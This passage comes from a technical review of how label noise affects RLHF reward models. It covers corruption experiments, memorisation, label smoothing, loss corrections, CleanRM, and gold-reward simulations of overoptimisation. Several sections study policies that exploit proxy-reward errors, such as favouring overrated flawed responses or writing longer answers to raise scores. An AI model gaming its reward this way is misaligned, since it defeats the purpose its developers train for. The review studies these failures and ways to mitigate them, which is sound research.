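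If a model's probabilities were calibrated to the corrupted labels, its average gap would halve by the time 25% of labels were swapped. The gap would halve at about 25% for pairs that start near 50–50 and at about 15% for pairs on which 95% of annotators agree. DeBERTa's half-point of 16.3% fits this range, but Gemma's 32.6% is above it. This suggests that Gemma's gaps stayed larger than the noisy labels justified, which could be an early sign of fitting individual labels. The evidence is weak, though, because the curve was fitted to only five corruption levels and three random seeds, and Wu reports no training loss that would settle the question.

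Wu also swapped 30% of the labels selectively. Swapping labels on the pairs with the largest reward gaps left most of the signal intact, while swapping those with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed it. This is surprising, because labels on close pairs are nearly random to begin with, so reversing them should remove little information. It also seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues, who got better reward models on the same dataset by flipping the labels with the lowest gaps. The two experiments may have ranked the pairs differently. Wang and colleagues flipped pairs whose average gap was negative, meaning that their models scored the rejected response higher, whereas Wu may have selected gaps close to zero. Until someone reconciles the two results, we should not conclude much about which wrong labels do the most harm.

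### Other corruption experiments on the same scale

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on HelpSteer2, where annotators grade each comparison on seven levels from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). Their loss function learns thresholds that divide the reward gap into seven ranges, one per level. To add noise, they replaced 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the labels with levels drawn uniformly at random, and trained for five epochs.

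Replacing a label with a random level reverses the preference three times in seven, turns it into a tie once in seven and keeps its direction three times in seven. If a tie counts as half a reversal, replacing 50% of the labels is equivalent to flipping 25% of them, and the table uses this conversion. The two test sets have different maximum scores, so the last column shows each loss of accuracy divided by the loss in the same study when the labels were pure noise.

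| Study | Corruption | Equivalent flips | Accuracy lost, points | Share of the loss under pure noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu, DeBERTa | 10% swapped | 10% | 0.9 | 5% |
| | 20% swapped | 20% | 2.5 | 14% |
| | 30% swapped | 30% | 4.5 | 26% |
| Afsharrad and colleagues, Llama | 25% replaced | 12.5% | 3.9 | 13% |
| | 50% replaced | 25% | 8.6 | 28% |
| | 75% replaced | 37.5% | 12.1 | 39% |

On this scale the studies agree fairly well that flipping 25–30% of the labels removes about a quarter of the achievable accuracy. The Llama figures are averages on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, where the score fell from 0.843 with clean labels to 0.804 at 25% replacement and 0.757 at 50%.

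The smallest of these Llama losses may be due to chance. Afsharrad and colleagues also tested a milder noise that moves a label up or down by one level and therefore never reverses a preference. Scores under this noise ranged from 0.808 to 0.846 with no trend, and the highest came from moving every label, so a difference of 0.04 between single runs is hard to interpret. The clean model's score also matches the one in their main experiments, which they report running for eight epochs instead of five, so the baseline may have trained for longer than the noisy models.

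These swaps add to errors already in the data. If a share $\varepsilon_0$ of the original labels is wrong, randomly swapping a share $s$ raises the total to $\varepsilon_0 + s - 2\varepsilon_0 s$, because some swaps correct a wrong label. Wu puts the original noise in HH-RLHF at 10–15%. The estimate from annotator agreement is higher, at about 25%. Starting from 25%, swapping 10% of the labels makes 30% of them wrong, and swapping 30% makes 40% wrong.

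In *PaTaRM*, Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025) compared Bradley–Terry reward models with a generative one, which writes evaluation criteria and a judgement before scoring a response. They trained both kinds on the same preference data from Qwen3 language models and flipped labels at random. The Bradley–Terry model's best accuracy declined steadily with 10–20% of labels flipped and fell to chance at 50%. Their generative model's best accuracy was slightly higher with 10–20% of labels flipped than with none. They suggest that mild noise makes the model rely less on superficial patterns.

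With 50% of the labels flipped, the generative model's accuracy dropped and then partly recovered during training. Interpolation is an unlikely cause, although the curve looks like double descent over training time. The labels contained nothing to learn, so the recovery must have come from knowledge the model already had. Jian and colleagues point to ranking ability from an earlier stage of fine-tuning and to averaging over several written judgements.

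They also report results for a simpler generative model, which reads two responses together and picks one. With 20% of the labels flipped, it learned more slowly, scoring 84.0% on RewardBench at step 64, compared with 86.2% with clean labels. By step 160 it had caught up, scoring 87.2% compared with 86.5%. With 50% of the labels flipped, its score fell from 81.4% to 49.9%.

### Did any model fit its wrong labels?

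None of these experiments trained a reward model to near-zero loss on deliberately corrupted labels, and none varied a network's width while keeping the noise and everything else fixed, so they neither show an interpolation peak nor rule one out.

The most direct evidence about memorisation comes from the Llama model trained only on random levels. Afsharrad and colleagues report that its training metrics barely improved in five epochs. The model had more than 900,000 parameters for each of HelpSteer2's 8,677 training comparisons, but it still could not fit them in that time. The effective model complexity of this training procedure was evidently below 8,677 for labels of this kind.

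With the original labels, the same kind of model predicted the exact level for 60% of training comparisons after five epochs, but only 30% of test comparisons. So it had begun to fit individual labels, but only where it could also use real patterns. Fitting one of seven levels is also harder than fitting which response was preferred, so a model trained on binary labels might memorise them sooner.

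Wang and colleagues trained a new reward model on the tenth of the HH-RLHF training set with the largest reward gaps between the chosen and rejected responses, averaged over their ten earlier reward models. The new model overfitted: training loss quickly fell to near zero while validation loss rose. It probably had few wrong labels to memorise, since GPT-4 agreed with nearly all the labels on comparable held-out pairs. The experiment used only one model size.

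In their full-dataset runs, accuracy on the original validation labels peaked at around 4,500 steps and then declined. With about 153,000 training comparisons and batches of 32, the peak came just before the end of the first pass through the data. They describe training as a single epoch, but some of their curves continue to about 10,000 steps, by which time most predicted probabilities were close to 0 or 1. The decline is consistent with memorisation starting on the second pass, and they report no second descent.

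Zhu and colleagues came closest to a size sweep at fixed noise, training three sizes of reward model on the same simulated labels. They report no double-descent peak as model size increases, but the sizes differ by factors of 8 and 3, so a narrow peak could fall between them.

### Label smoothing

The standard preference loss rewards an infinite gap. Label smoothing removes this incentive by replacing the hard label with a probability. If the target for the chosen response is 0.9, the loss becomes

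$$L(g) = -0.9\log\sigma(g) - 0.1\log\sigma(-g),$$

where $g$ is the reward gap, chosen minus rejected. Its slope is $\sigma(g)-0.9$, so the loss is lowest where the predicted probability is 0.9. That happens at $g = \log 9 \approx 2.20$, where the loss is about 0.325.

| Target for the chosen response | Best gap | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | infinite | 0 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.056 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.325 |
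| 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.500 |

A model trained with a target of 0.9 cannot reach zero loss, but it can still reach zero training error. If it is flexible enough, it can score every chosen response 2.20 higher than the rejected one, including responses that an annotator chose by mistake. Smoothing limits how confident the model becomes about a wrong label but does not make it less likely to learn that label.

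The smoothed loss also equals the average loss from flipping each label with probability 10%. It therefore shrinks the gaps as flips would, without adding errors to the labels. With unlimited data it leaves every ranking unchanged, so it cannot correct biased labels.

For a linear reward head trained to convergence, smoothing may restore the sharp peak of linear regression. Minimizing the smoothed loss requires every gap to equal exactly 2.20, rather than just be positive, so the threshold moves to one feature per comparison, as in least squares. This is consistent with the translation models of Nakkiran and colleagues, which showed a peak despite 10% smoothing. Smoothing is not a substitute for early stopping or a weight penalty.

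Soft labels can still help in practice. When Wang and colleagues used them on the tenth of their data with the strongest preferences, training loss no longer approached zero and validation performance improved significantly. They conclude that the soft labels kept the model from relying on surface patterns. Since few of those labels were wrong, the improvement came from limiting overconfidence rather than resisting noise.

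### Iterative data smoothing

Zhu and colleagues let the reward model choose its own soft labels. Their method, iterative data smoothing, repeats two steps in each epoch.

1. Update the reward model on the current labels.
2. Move each label part of the way towards the model's prediction, $y \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,y + \beta\,\sigma(g)$, starting from $y = 1$ for the recorded choice.

The language-model experiments used $\beta = 0.7$. If the model gives a recorded choice a probability of only 0.3, the label drops to 0.51 after one epoch and 0.36 after two, at which point it favours the other response. After three epochs, the original label makes up less than 3% of the target, so the model has almost none of it left to memorise.

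This prevents memorisation, but it makes the first epoch decisive. If the model has learned by then to prefer longer responses, the new labels will repeat that preference, because the method relies only on the model's own predictions to identify wrong labels.

In their supporting theory, Zhu and colleagues show that if $\beta$ is suitably small, gaps for frequently compared responses converge towards the observed preference rates, while rarely compared responses keep nearly equal scores. This would fix the failure in their three-armed bandit, where one unlucky comparison produces an infinite gap. But in their equations, training reaches equilibrium only when every gap is zero, so the guarantee requires $\beta$ times the training time to be far below 1. A value of 0.7 per epoch is well outside that range, so the guarantee does not cover the experiments.

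In those experiments, the test loss of the smoothed models kept falling until it levelled off, while the models trained without smoothing soon overfitted. Larger models improved more after the first epoch. For each reward model, Zhu and colleagues then trained policies on the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. The smoothed models still gave better policies, so smoothing had a benefit beyond that of early stopping.

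### Flipping suspect labels

A developer who can identify wrong labels can reverse them. Wang and colleagues did this for HH-RLHF pairs on which the average of their ten reward models contradicted the label. They ranked pairs by the gap between the average score of the response labeled as preferred and that of the rejected response. A reward model trained only on the 20% of pairs with the lowest gaps did worse than random guessing on the validation set. After they flipped those labels, a new model trained on the same pairs learned something useful. On the 500 validation pairs with the lowest gaps, GPT-4 agreed with 16.4% of the human labels, which also suggests that most of those labels were wrong.

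However, the voting models learned from the same dataset, so flipping labels corrects errors that conflict with the majority pattern but reinforces errors that are part of it. For example, if most annotators favour long answers, all ten models will tend to favour them too, and flipping will reverse some labels where an annotator correctly chose the shorter answer.

The measured benefit of flipping or softening suspect labels depends on which labels are used for evaluation. On the original validation labels, plain training initially scored higher than these methods, but its accuracy later declined. On GPT-4's labels, and on the pairs where GPT-4 and the annotators agreed, plain training fluctuated widely, while the other methods were stable and did better overall. Wang and colleagues interpret plain training's advantage on the original labels as overfitting to noise.

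Flipping makes it easier for a model to fit every training label, because the labels now agree with the general pattern. After Wang and colleagues flipped the lowest 10%, predicted probabilities moved close to 0 or 1 in about 5,000 steps instead of 10,000. A model trained on cleaner labels reaches the interpolation threshold earlier, but it has fewer mistakes to memorise.

### Correcting the loss for a known noise rate

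If a developer knows that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels were flipped at random, the loss itself can compensate. One version, the unbiased correction, is

$$\tilde L(g) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(g) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-g)}{1-2\varepsilon}, \qquad \ell(g) = -\log\sigma(g).$$

This loss, averaged over the random flips, equals the loss on the correct labels. It subtracts some of the loss for the opposite label, whereas label smoothing adds it. Another version, forward correction, keeps the usual form of the loss but trains the model to predict the noisy label, whose probability is $(1-\varepsilon)\sigma(g)+\varepsilon\,\sigma(-g)$.

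The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the gap in the direction of the recorded label. Both corrections assume 20% flips.

| Loss | Gap −5 | Gap 0 | Gap 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.007 |
| Smoothed, target 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.40 | −0.09 |
| Unbiased correction | 1.33 | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| Forward correction | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.005 |

At a gap of −5, the model's scores strongly contradict the label. The plain, smoothed and unbiased losses all have large gradients towards fitting the label anyway. Forward correction has a gradient close to zero because it accounts for the label probably being wrong, so it limits memorisation once the model has learned the general pattern.

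The unbiased correction has the opposite problem. It still pushes the gap wider at 5, and the corrected loss falls towards minus infinity as the gap grows. A model that can fit every label will therefore increase its gaps faster than it would with the plain loss. The correction removes bias only on average over many possible sets of flips, and each model trains on just one set. Training with the correction needs early stopping even more than plain training does.

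### CleanRM and SelectiveRM

In practice the noise rate is unknown and varies from one response to another. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate it in *CleanRM* using a small clean dataset. Their reward models learn from single responses marked good or bad instead of from pairs. For each response, a second small network predicts the chance that it would be marked bad if it were good, and the chance that it would be marked good if it were bad. They train this network so that the corrected labels and the content of the responses together resemble the clean data as closely as possible. They then train the reward model with the unbiased correction.

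They tested the method on three datasets, keeping 5% of the training data clean and flipping labels in the rest with a probability that depended on the response. The table gives $R^2$ on clean test labels, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Forward correction, one rate for all responses | −0.100 | 0.403 | 0.684 |
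| SelectiveRM | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

SelectiveRM, an earlier method of Pan's, also compares labels together with the content of the responses, but uses no clean data. It achieves most of the improvement, so clean labels help but are not essential. Pan and colleagues call it a heuristic that lacks CleanRM's guarantee that the corrected loss is unbiased when the estimated noise rates are right. CleanRM had the lowest squared error on all three datasets, though several other methods had a lower average absolute error.

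Knowing which labels are likely to be wrong matters most. When Pan and colleagues gave CleanRM a single noise rate for all responses, $R^2$ on HelpSteer fell from 0.343 to 0.100. Keeping a separate rate for each response but switching to forward correction lowered it to 0.232. CleanRM's advantage also carried over to policy training. A Qwen3-8B model trained on CleanRM's scores reached 0.794 on a safety benchmark, compared with 0.665 after plain reward modelling.

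Pan and colleagues attribute the failure of plain training to memorised noise. But all their methods, including plain training, used early stopping on held-out data, with a maximum of 600 epochs. The held-out labels had the same kind of noise, so held-out results could not reveal a systematic error. Because the flips depended on the response, a model could learn them as a general pattern without memorising individual labels. CleanRM's advantage is therefore better explained as correcting a bias that would persist even in a model far below the interpolation threshold.

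### Why these gains do not reveal a peak

If a regulariser improves a reward model, that shows only that the model had room to improve. Label smoothing can help by limiting overconfidence, iterative smoothing by protecting what the model learned in the first epoch, and CleanRM by correcting predictable errors. None of these gains requires the model to be near a threshold.

In linear regression, the best penalty helps a lot near the threshold and very little far above or below it. A benefit that rose and then fell as reward models grew would therefore be evidence of a peak, but the available comparisons include too few sizes to show this. On PKU-SafeRLHF, CleanRM raised $R^2$ by 0.153 with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and by 0.106 with a 32-billion-parameter one. With Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, the gains were 0.141 and 0.135. The smaller gains could mean that the larger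 models are past a peak, but better pretrained features would produce the same pattern. Pan and colleagues also put the same small network on top of every language model, so most of the increase in size may not have added capacity to memorise labels.

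## Simulations with a known true reward: what label noise does to the trained policy

Corrupted labels lower a reward model's accuracy, but developers care more about the policy trained on its scores. Measuring that policy's true reward with human labels takes another round of expensive comparisons. Simulations avoid this cost by using the scores of a second, larger reward model as the true reward.

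### The gold-reward design

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced the design that later studies copied.

1. A policy writes two responses to each prompt.
2. A large, fixed gold reward model scores both, and the higher-scoring response becomes the preferred one.
3. A smaller reward model, the proxy, trains on these preference labels.
4. The researchers push the policy towards high proxy scores, either with reinforcement learning or with best-of-N selection, which samples N responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.
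5. They track the gold reward of the results.

They measure how far they have pushed the policy by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the initial policy, $K$. For best-of-N selection,

$$K = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N},$$

which is 1.8 for N = 16 and 8.4 for N = 12,500.

As $K$ grows, gold reward typically rises and then falls because of overoptimisation, while the proxy's scores keep rising. Gao and colleagues found that gold reward under best-of-N selection follows $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, where $d = \sqrt{K}$, and peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. They chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it also predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

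The gold model had 6 billion parameters. The proxies had 3 million to 3 billion parameters and were trained on 90,000 comparisons, or 33 to 33,000 parameters per comparison. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ changed smoothly with proxy size, and larger proxies led to higher gold reward. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than guessing. Above that, more data helped proxies of every size.

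These sweeps show no peak along either axis, but the labels contained no noise and the standard run was apparently a single pass. In one side experiment that repeated the data, validation log loss was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes over the same ones, and 0.655 after one pass over 8,000. If the proxies had memorised their labels, validation loss would normally have risen above 0.693, the loss from guessing, so they were evidently still far from interpolation after four passes. The extra passes did not change gold reward.

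### Adding 25% label noise

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the design with open models and flipped 25% of the labels. A 7-billion-parameter gold model scored responses from a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. The proxy reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters and trained for five epochs on responses to 46,000 prompts.

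Noise made overoptimisation easier to produce. With clean labels, Coste and colleagues had difficulty observing it under best-of-N selection, even with 12,500 samples per prompt. With noisy labels, larger proxies and larger datasets still gave better results, as in the noise-free experiments of 2022. This is better evidence against a double descent peak than a sweep with only one pass over the data, because the proxies were trained on every wrong label five times. But the experiments tested only three proxy sizes, with gaps of about 6-fold and 30-fold between them, and could easily have missed a peak.

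Much of the damage may come from each label carrying less information. With a quarter of the labels flipped, 46,000 comparisons carry roughly as much information as 11,500 clean ones. Gao and colleagues had already found that smaller datasets lead to more overoptimisation.

Coste and colleagues' remedy was an ensemble of five proxies, trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They tried three ways of combining the scores $R_1,\dots,R_5$ of a response:

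- the mean;
- the minimum, so that one sceptical member is enough to hold a score down;
- the mean minus a penalty for disagreement, $\bar R - \lambda\operatorname{Var}(R_i)$.

With 44-million-parameter proxies and best-of-N selection, ensembles raised final gold reward over single proxies by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. Scoring responses by the ensemble's minimum or penalised mean stopped overoptimisation in both cases. Using the plain mean still led to overoptimisation with noisy labels, because one member that badly overrates a response can pull the average up.

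In reinforcement learning, the two cautious methods also needed a small penalty (weight 0.01) on divergence from the initial policy. A single proxy needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final reward.

### Does the ensemble gain point to a threshold?

Ensembles helped image classifiers most near the interpolation threshold, so the larger gain with noisy preferences could mean that the proxies were near the threshold too. Coste and colleagues also found that the five proxies disagreed much more when trained on noisy labels.

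However, in the regression theory, noise increases variance at every model size, so more disagreement alone is not enough to conclude that a model is near the threshold. The five proxies were also trained on the same wrong labels, so averaging them could cancel only the differences caused by random seeds.

The ensemble's win rate is the share of prompts on which its response has a higher gold reward than a single proxy's. For the penalised mean with 44-million-parameter proxies, the best-of-N win rate was 57.2% with clean labels and 58.2% with noisy ones, a difference within the measurement error. The difference in percentage gains between clean and noisy labels must therefore come from the size of the wins, a lower starting point for single proxies, or both.

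The win rates with 25% noise do not show the gain rising and then falling as proxies grew, which is the pattern we would expect if variance near a threshold caused the gain.

| Proxy parameters | Parameters per comparison | Win rate, best-of-N | Win rate, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 150 | 61.3% | 59.0% |
| 44 million | 960 | 58.2% | 63.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 28,000 | 73.8% | 63.1% |

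The largest proxies gained most under best-of-N selection. They may have memorised more labels in five epochs and so come closest to the threshold from below, but this is a guess without their training error. A simpler explanation covers all three sizes and applies at any distance from a threshold. When a single proxy chooses among 12,500 responses, it often picks one it happens to overrate. A proxy trained with another seed is unlikely to overrate it by as much, so a conservative ensemble rejects it.

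### The √log M law

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (September 2026) ran the largest simulation with noisy labels. Their paper, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studies how much gold reward a developer can gain from $M$ comparisons.

The theory treats a policy's job as picking one response from a pool whose true rewards are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected gain over an uninformed choice is then at most

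$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. The data term arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses. The comparisons carry no information about any other response, so the best a policy can do is pick the top one among those it has data on. The largest of $m$ normal draws lies at most about $\sqrt{2\log m}$ standard deviations above the mean.

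This limit is the same for clean and noisy labels, because it depends only on which responses appear in the data. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a suitable choice of comparisons achieves the same rate of growth under Bradley–Terry noise, with a smaller constant. That proof uses an ideal proxy, which scores each response at its expected true reward given the data, so it doesn't cover trained networks that memorise wrong labels.

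The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, all from the Qwen3 family. For each of 1,000 prompts, Aouad and colleagues sampled 600 responses and paired them into 300 comparisons, using each response once. They increased $M$ from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. They trained every proxy for one pass over the data, updating all its parameters.

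In the noisy runs, sampling each label from the Bradley–Terry model changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. These errors fall mostly on pairs with similar true rewards, unlike the random flips of Coste and colleagues.

For evaluation, they sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-N selection reached at any N. They also tried exponential tilting, which reweights the same responses to favour high proxy scores and approximates an ideal form of reinforcement learning. Neither method trains a policy. For each setting, they fitted $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$ to ten proxies trained on different amounts of data. The table gives the share of variance this curve explains.

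| Proxy | Labels | R², best-of-N | R², tilting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | clean | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| 0.6 billion | noisy | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| 1.7 billion | clean | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 1.7 billion | noisy | 0.963 | 0.953 |
| 4 billion | clean | 0.972 | 0.970 |

This growth is slow, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ only from 2.53 to 3.55. The evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for this exact form. With noisy labels and the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fits slightly better, at 0.954 for best-of-N. Growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$ fits much worse in every setting.

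### Could the fit hide a dip?

A sample-wise peak in test error would appear in these plots as a dip, where a proxy trained on more data earns less gold reward than one trained on less. Aouad and colleagues say the noisy points follow the same trend a little less tightly, and they mention no dip.

A high R² does not rule out a dip. Suppose the ten proxies are equally spaced along the $\sqrt{\log M}$ axis, as they are for the 0.6-billion-parameter model. An R² of 0.992 then limits any drop between neighbouring points to about 2% of the total growth. An R² of 0.951 allows a drop of about 21%, if nearly all the scatter comes from those two points. The noisy runs therefore exclude a large collapse but not a moderate dip. Neighbouring datasets also differ in size by a factor of about two, so a narrow dip could fall between them.

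Aouad and colleagues report gold reward at the best N for each proxy, which amounts to stopping the optimisation at the ideal moment. This would make a dip in gold reward look smaller, because a proxy with a few very large errors can still score well at a small N.

The larger problem is that training probably never came near interpolation. Each update used 600 comparisons, so the smallest run had one update and the largest had 500. One small update can't fit 600 noisy labels. Because the number of updates grew with the dataset, the proxies most likely stayed on the same side of the interpolation threshold at every dataset size.

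The noisy runs also cover only the 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter proxies. The 4-billion-parameter proxy, which has the most capacity to memorise, was trained only on clean labels.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, alternated between training a policy and collecting 1,000 new comparisons of its responses. They trained each proxy reward model for five epochs. After four rounds, a proxy trained on all the accumulated data led to higher gold reward than one trained on a sample the size of a single round. But the labels were clean, and two dataset sizes are too few to trace a curve of gold reward against dataset size.

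### Why average test error can mislead

Selecting for high scores favours responses that the proxy overrates. A small best-of-N example with three proxies shows how much this can matter. In the example, the true rewards of a policy's responses are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

- Proxy A adds an independent normal error with standard deviation 0.5 to the true reward. It ranks 85.2% of pairs correctly.
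- Proxy B has an error with standard deviation 1 and ranks 75.0% correctly. It could represent a reward model at a modest interpolation peak.
- Proxy C is the same as A except on 1% of responses, which share some flaw, such as an invented citation. Their true reward is 0, but the proxy scores them above everything else. It ranks 84.5% of pairs correctly.

| N | True reward with A | True reward with B | True reward with C |
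|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.38 | 1.09 | 1.24 |
| 100 | 2.24 | 1.77 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 2.90 | 2.29 | 0.00 |

With N = 100, the chance that no response in the sample has the flaw is $0.99^{100} = 0.37$. In that case, proxy C does as well as A and scores 2.24. Otherwise it picks a flawed response and scores 0, so its average is 0.82. With N = 1,000, the sample almost always contains a flawed response.

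B is ten points less accurate than A, and its gain is about a fifth smaller at every N. C's accuracy is less than one point below A's, but its gain disappears entirely as N grows. C would score far higher than B on a test set of ordinary pairs.

Only C overoptimises. Gao and colleagues prove that when errors are independent and normal, true reward rises by a fixed share of any increase in proxy score, here 80% for A and 50% for B, so it never falls as selection gets stronger. True reward did fall in their experiments, so some of the errors there must have been of another kind. They attribute these mainly to responses unlike those in the training data.

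An interpolation peak could produce errors like B's, C's or both. In linear regression, the largest errors near the threshold affect responses that differ from the others in ways the training data barely cover, and strong selection can find such responses. A peak might therefore hurt a policy more than its effect on accuracy suggests. But a reward model far below the threshold can also badly overrate a rarely compared response, as in the three-armed bandit. Such a failure is therefore not evidence of a peak.

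The simulations give mixed evidence on whether a proxy reward model's validation loss predicts overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with equal validation loss are equally robust, whatever their size and amount of training data. But when Coste and colleagues trained five 44-million-parameter proxies on clean labels, the one with the highest validation loss did not lead to overoptimisation, while others with lower losses did.

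Wolf and colleagues argue that comparing average scores misses disagreements at the high end of the reward scale, which affect policy training most. They put the proxy and gold rewards on a common scale and compared their whole distributions. The mismatch grew again as the policy moved far from its starting point, even in later rounds, when the average scores had become much closer.

### How accuracy relates to policy quality

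Recent evidence on real reward models depends on how hard developers optimise. *RewardBench 2* reports a correlation of 0.87 between accuracy and results from best-of-16 selection across 113 reward models. Best-of-16 is light optimisation, and a flaw that affects 1% of responses appears in only 15% of sets of 16 responses, so proxy C would still look good.

The relationship is much weaker in policy training. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and measured the gain with a separate gold model. The rank correlation between reward model accuracy and gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

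Their theory explains part of this. Policy-gradient training favours a response in proportion to its probability multiplied by how far its score exceeds the policy's average score. Overrating a very unlikely response therefore has almost no effect, at least for a limited training time. Underrating a mediocre response can help. In one of their examples, the best response has a true reward of 1, a more common one has 0.8, and the rest have −1. A policy trained on the true rewards first concentrates on the 0.8 response and stalls there. If the proxy wrongly scores that response at −1, the policy moves straight to the best one.

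Shang and colleagues used this theory to design an accuracy measure that ignores misrankings when all the rejected responses score below the policy's average. It usually predicted the gain better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain also stayed below 0.4.

*RewardBench 2* trained policies with 17 reward models and found that reward models suited to the policy led to similar results, even though their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. If the same holds near an interpolation threshold, a dip of several points in reward-model accuracy could leave the final policy unchanged. However, the paper reported each policy's best checkpoint, which hides any later decline.

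How well a reward model's accuracy predicts policy quality also depends on the test pairs. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies with 17 reward models. Accuracy on an existing multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in policy quality, while accuracy on the paper's own benchmark of cultural awareness explained more than 60%.

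Even a well-chosen test set goes out of date as the policy changes. In a two-dimensional toy problem, *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) started with a reward model that ranked the initial policy's outputs accurately. As training changed the policy, the reward model's accuracy on the new outputs dropped quickly, and true reward rose and then fell. Retraining the reward model with more weight on examples typical of the current policy restored its accuracy on that policy's outputs, and after three rounds the policy was close to optimal.

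Larger reward models may cope better with this shift. *Nemotron-Cascade* found that policies trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised their scores partly by writing longer responses. Policies trained with a 72-billion-parameter reward model kept their response lengths much more stable and did best on a chat benchmark. A reward model's resistance to this kind of exploitation mattered more than its score on a reward-model benchmark, and a higher score did not always mean a better policy.
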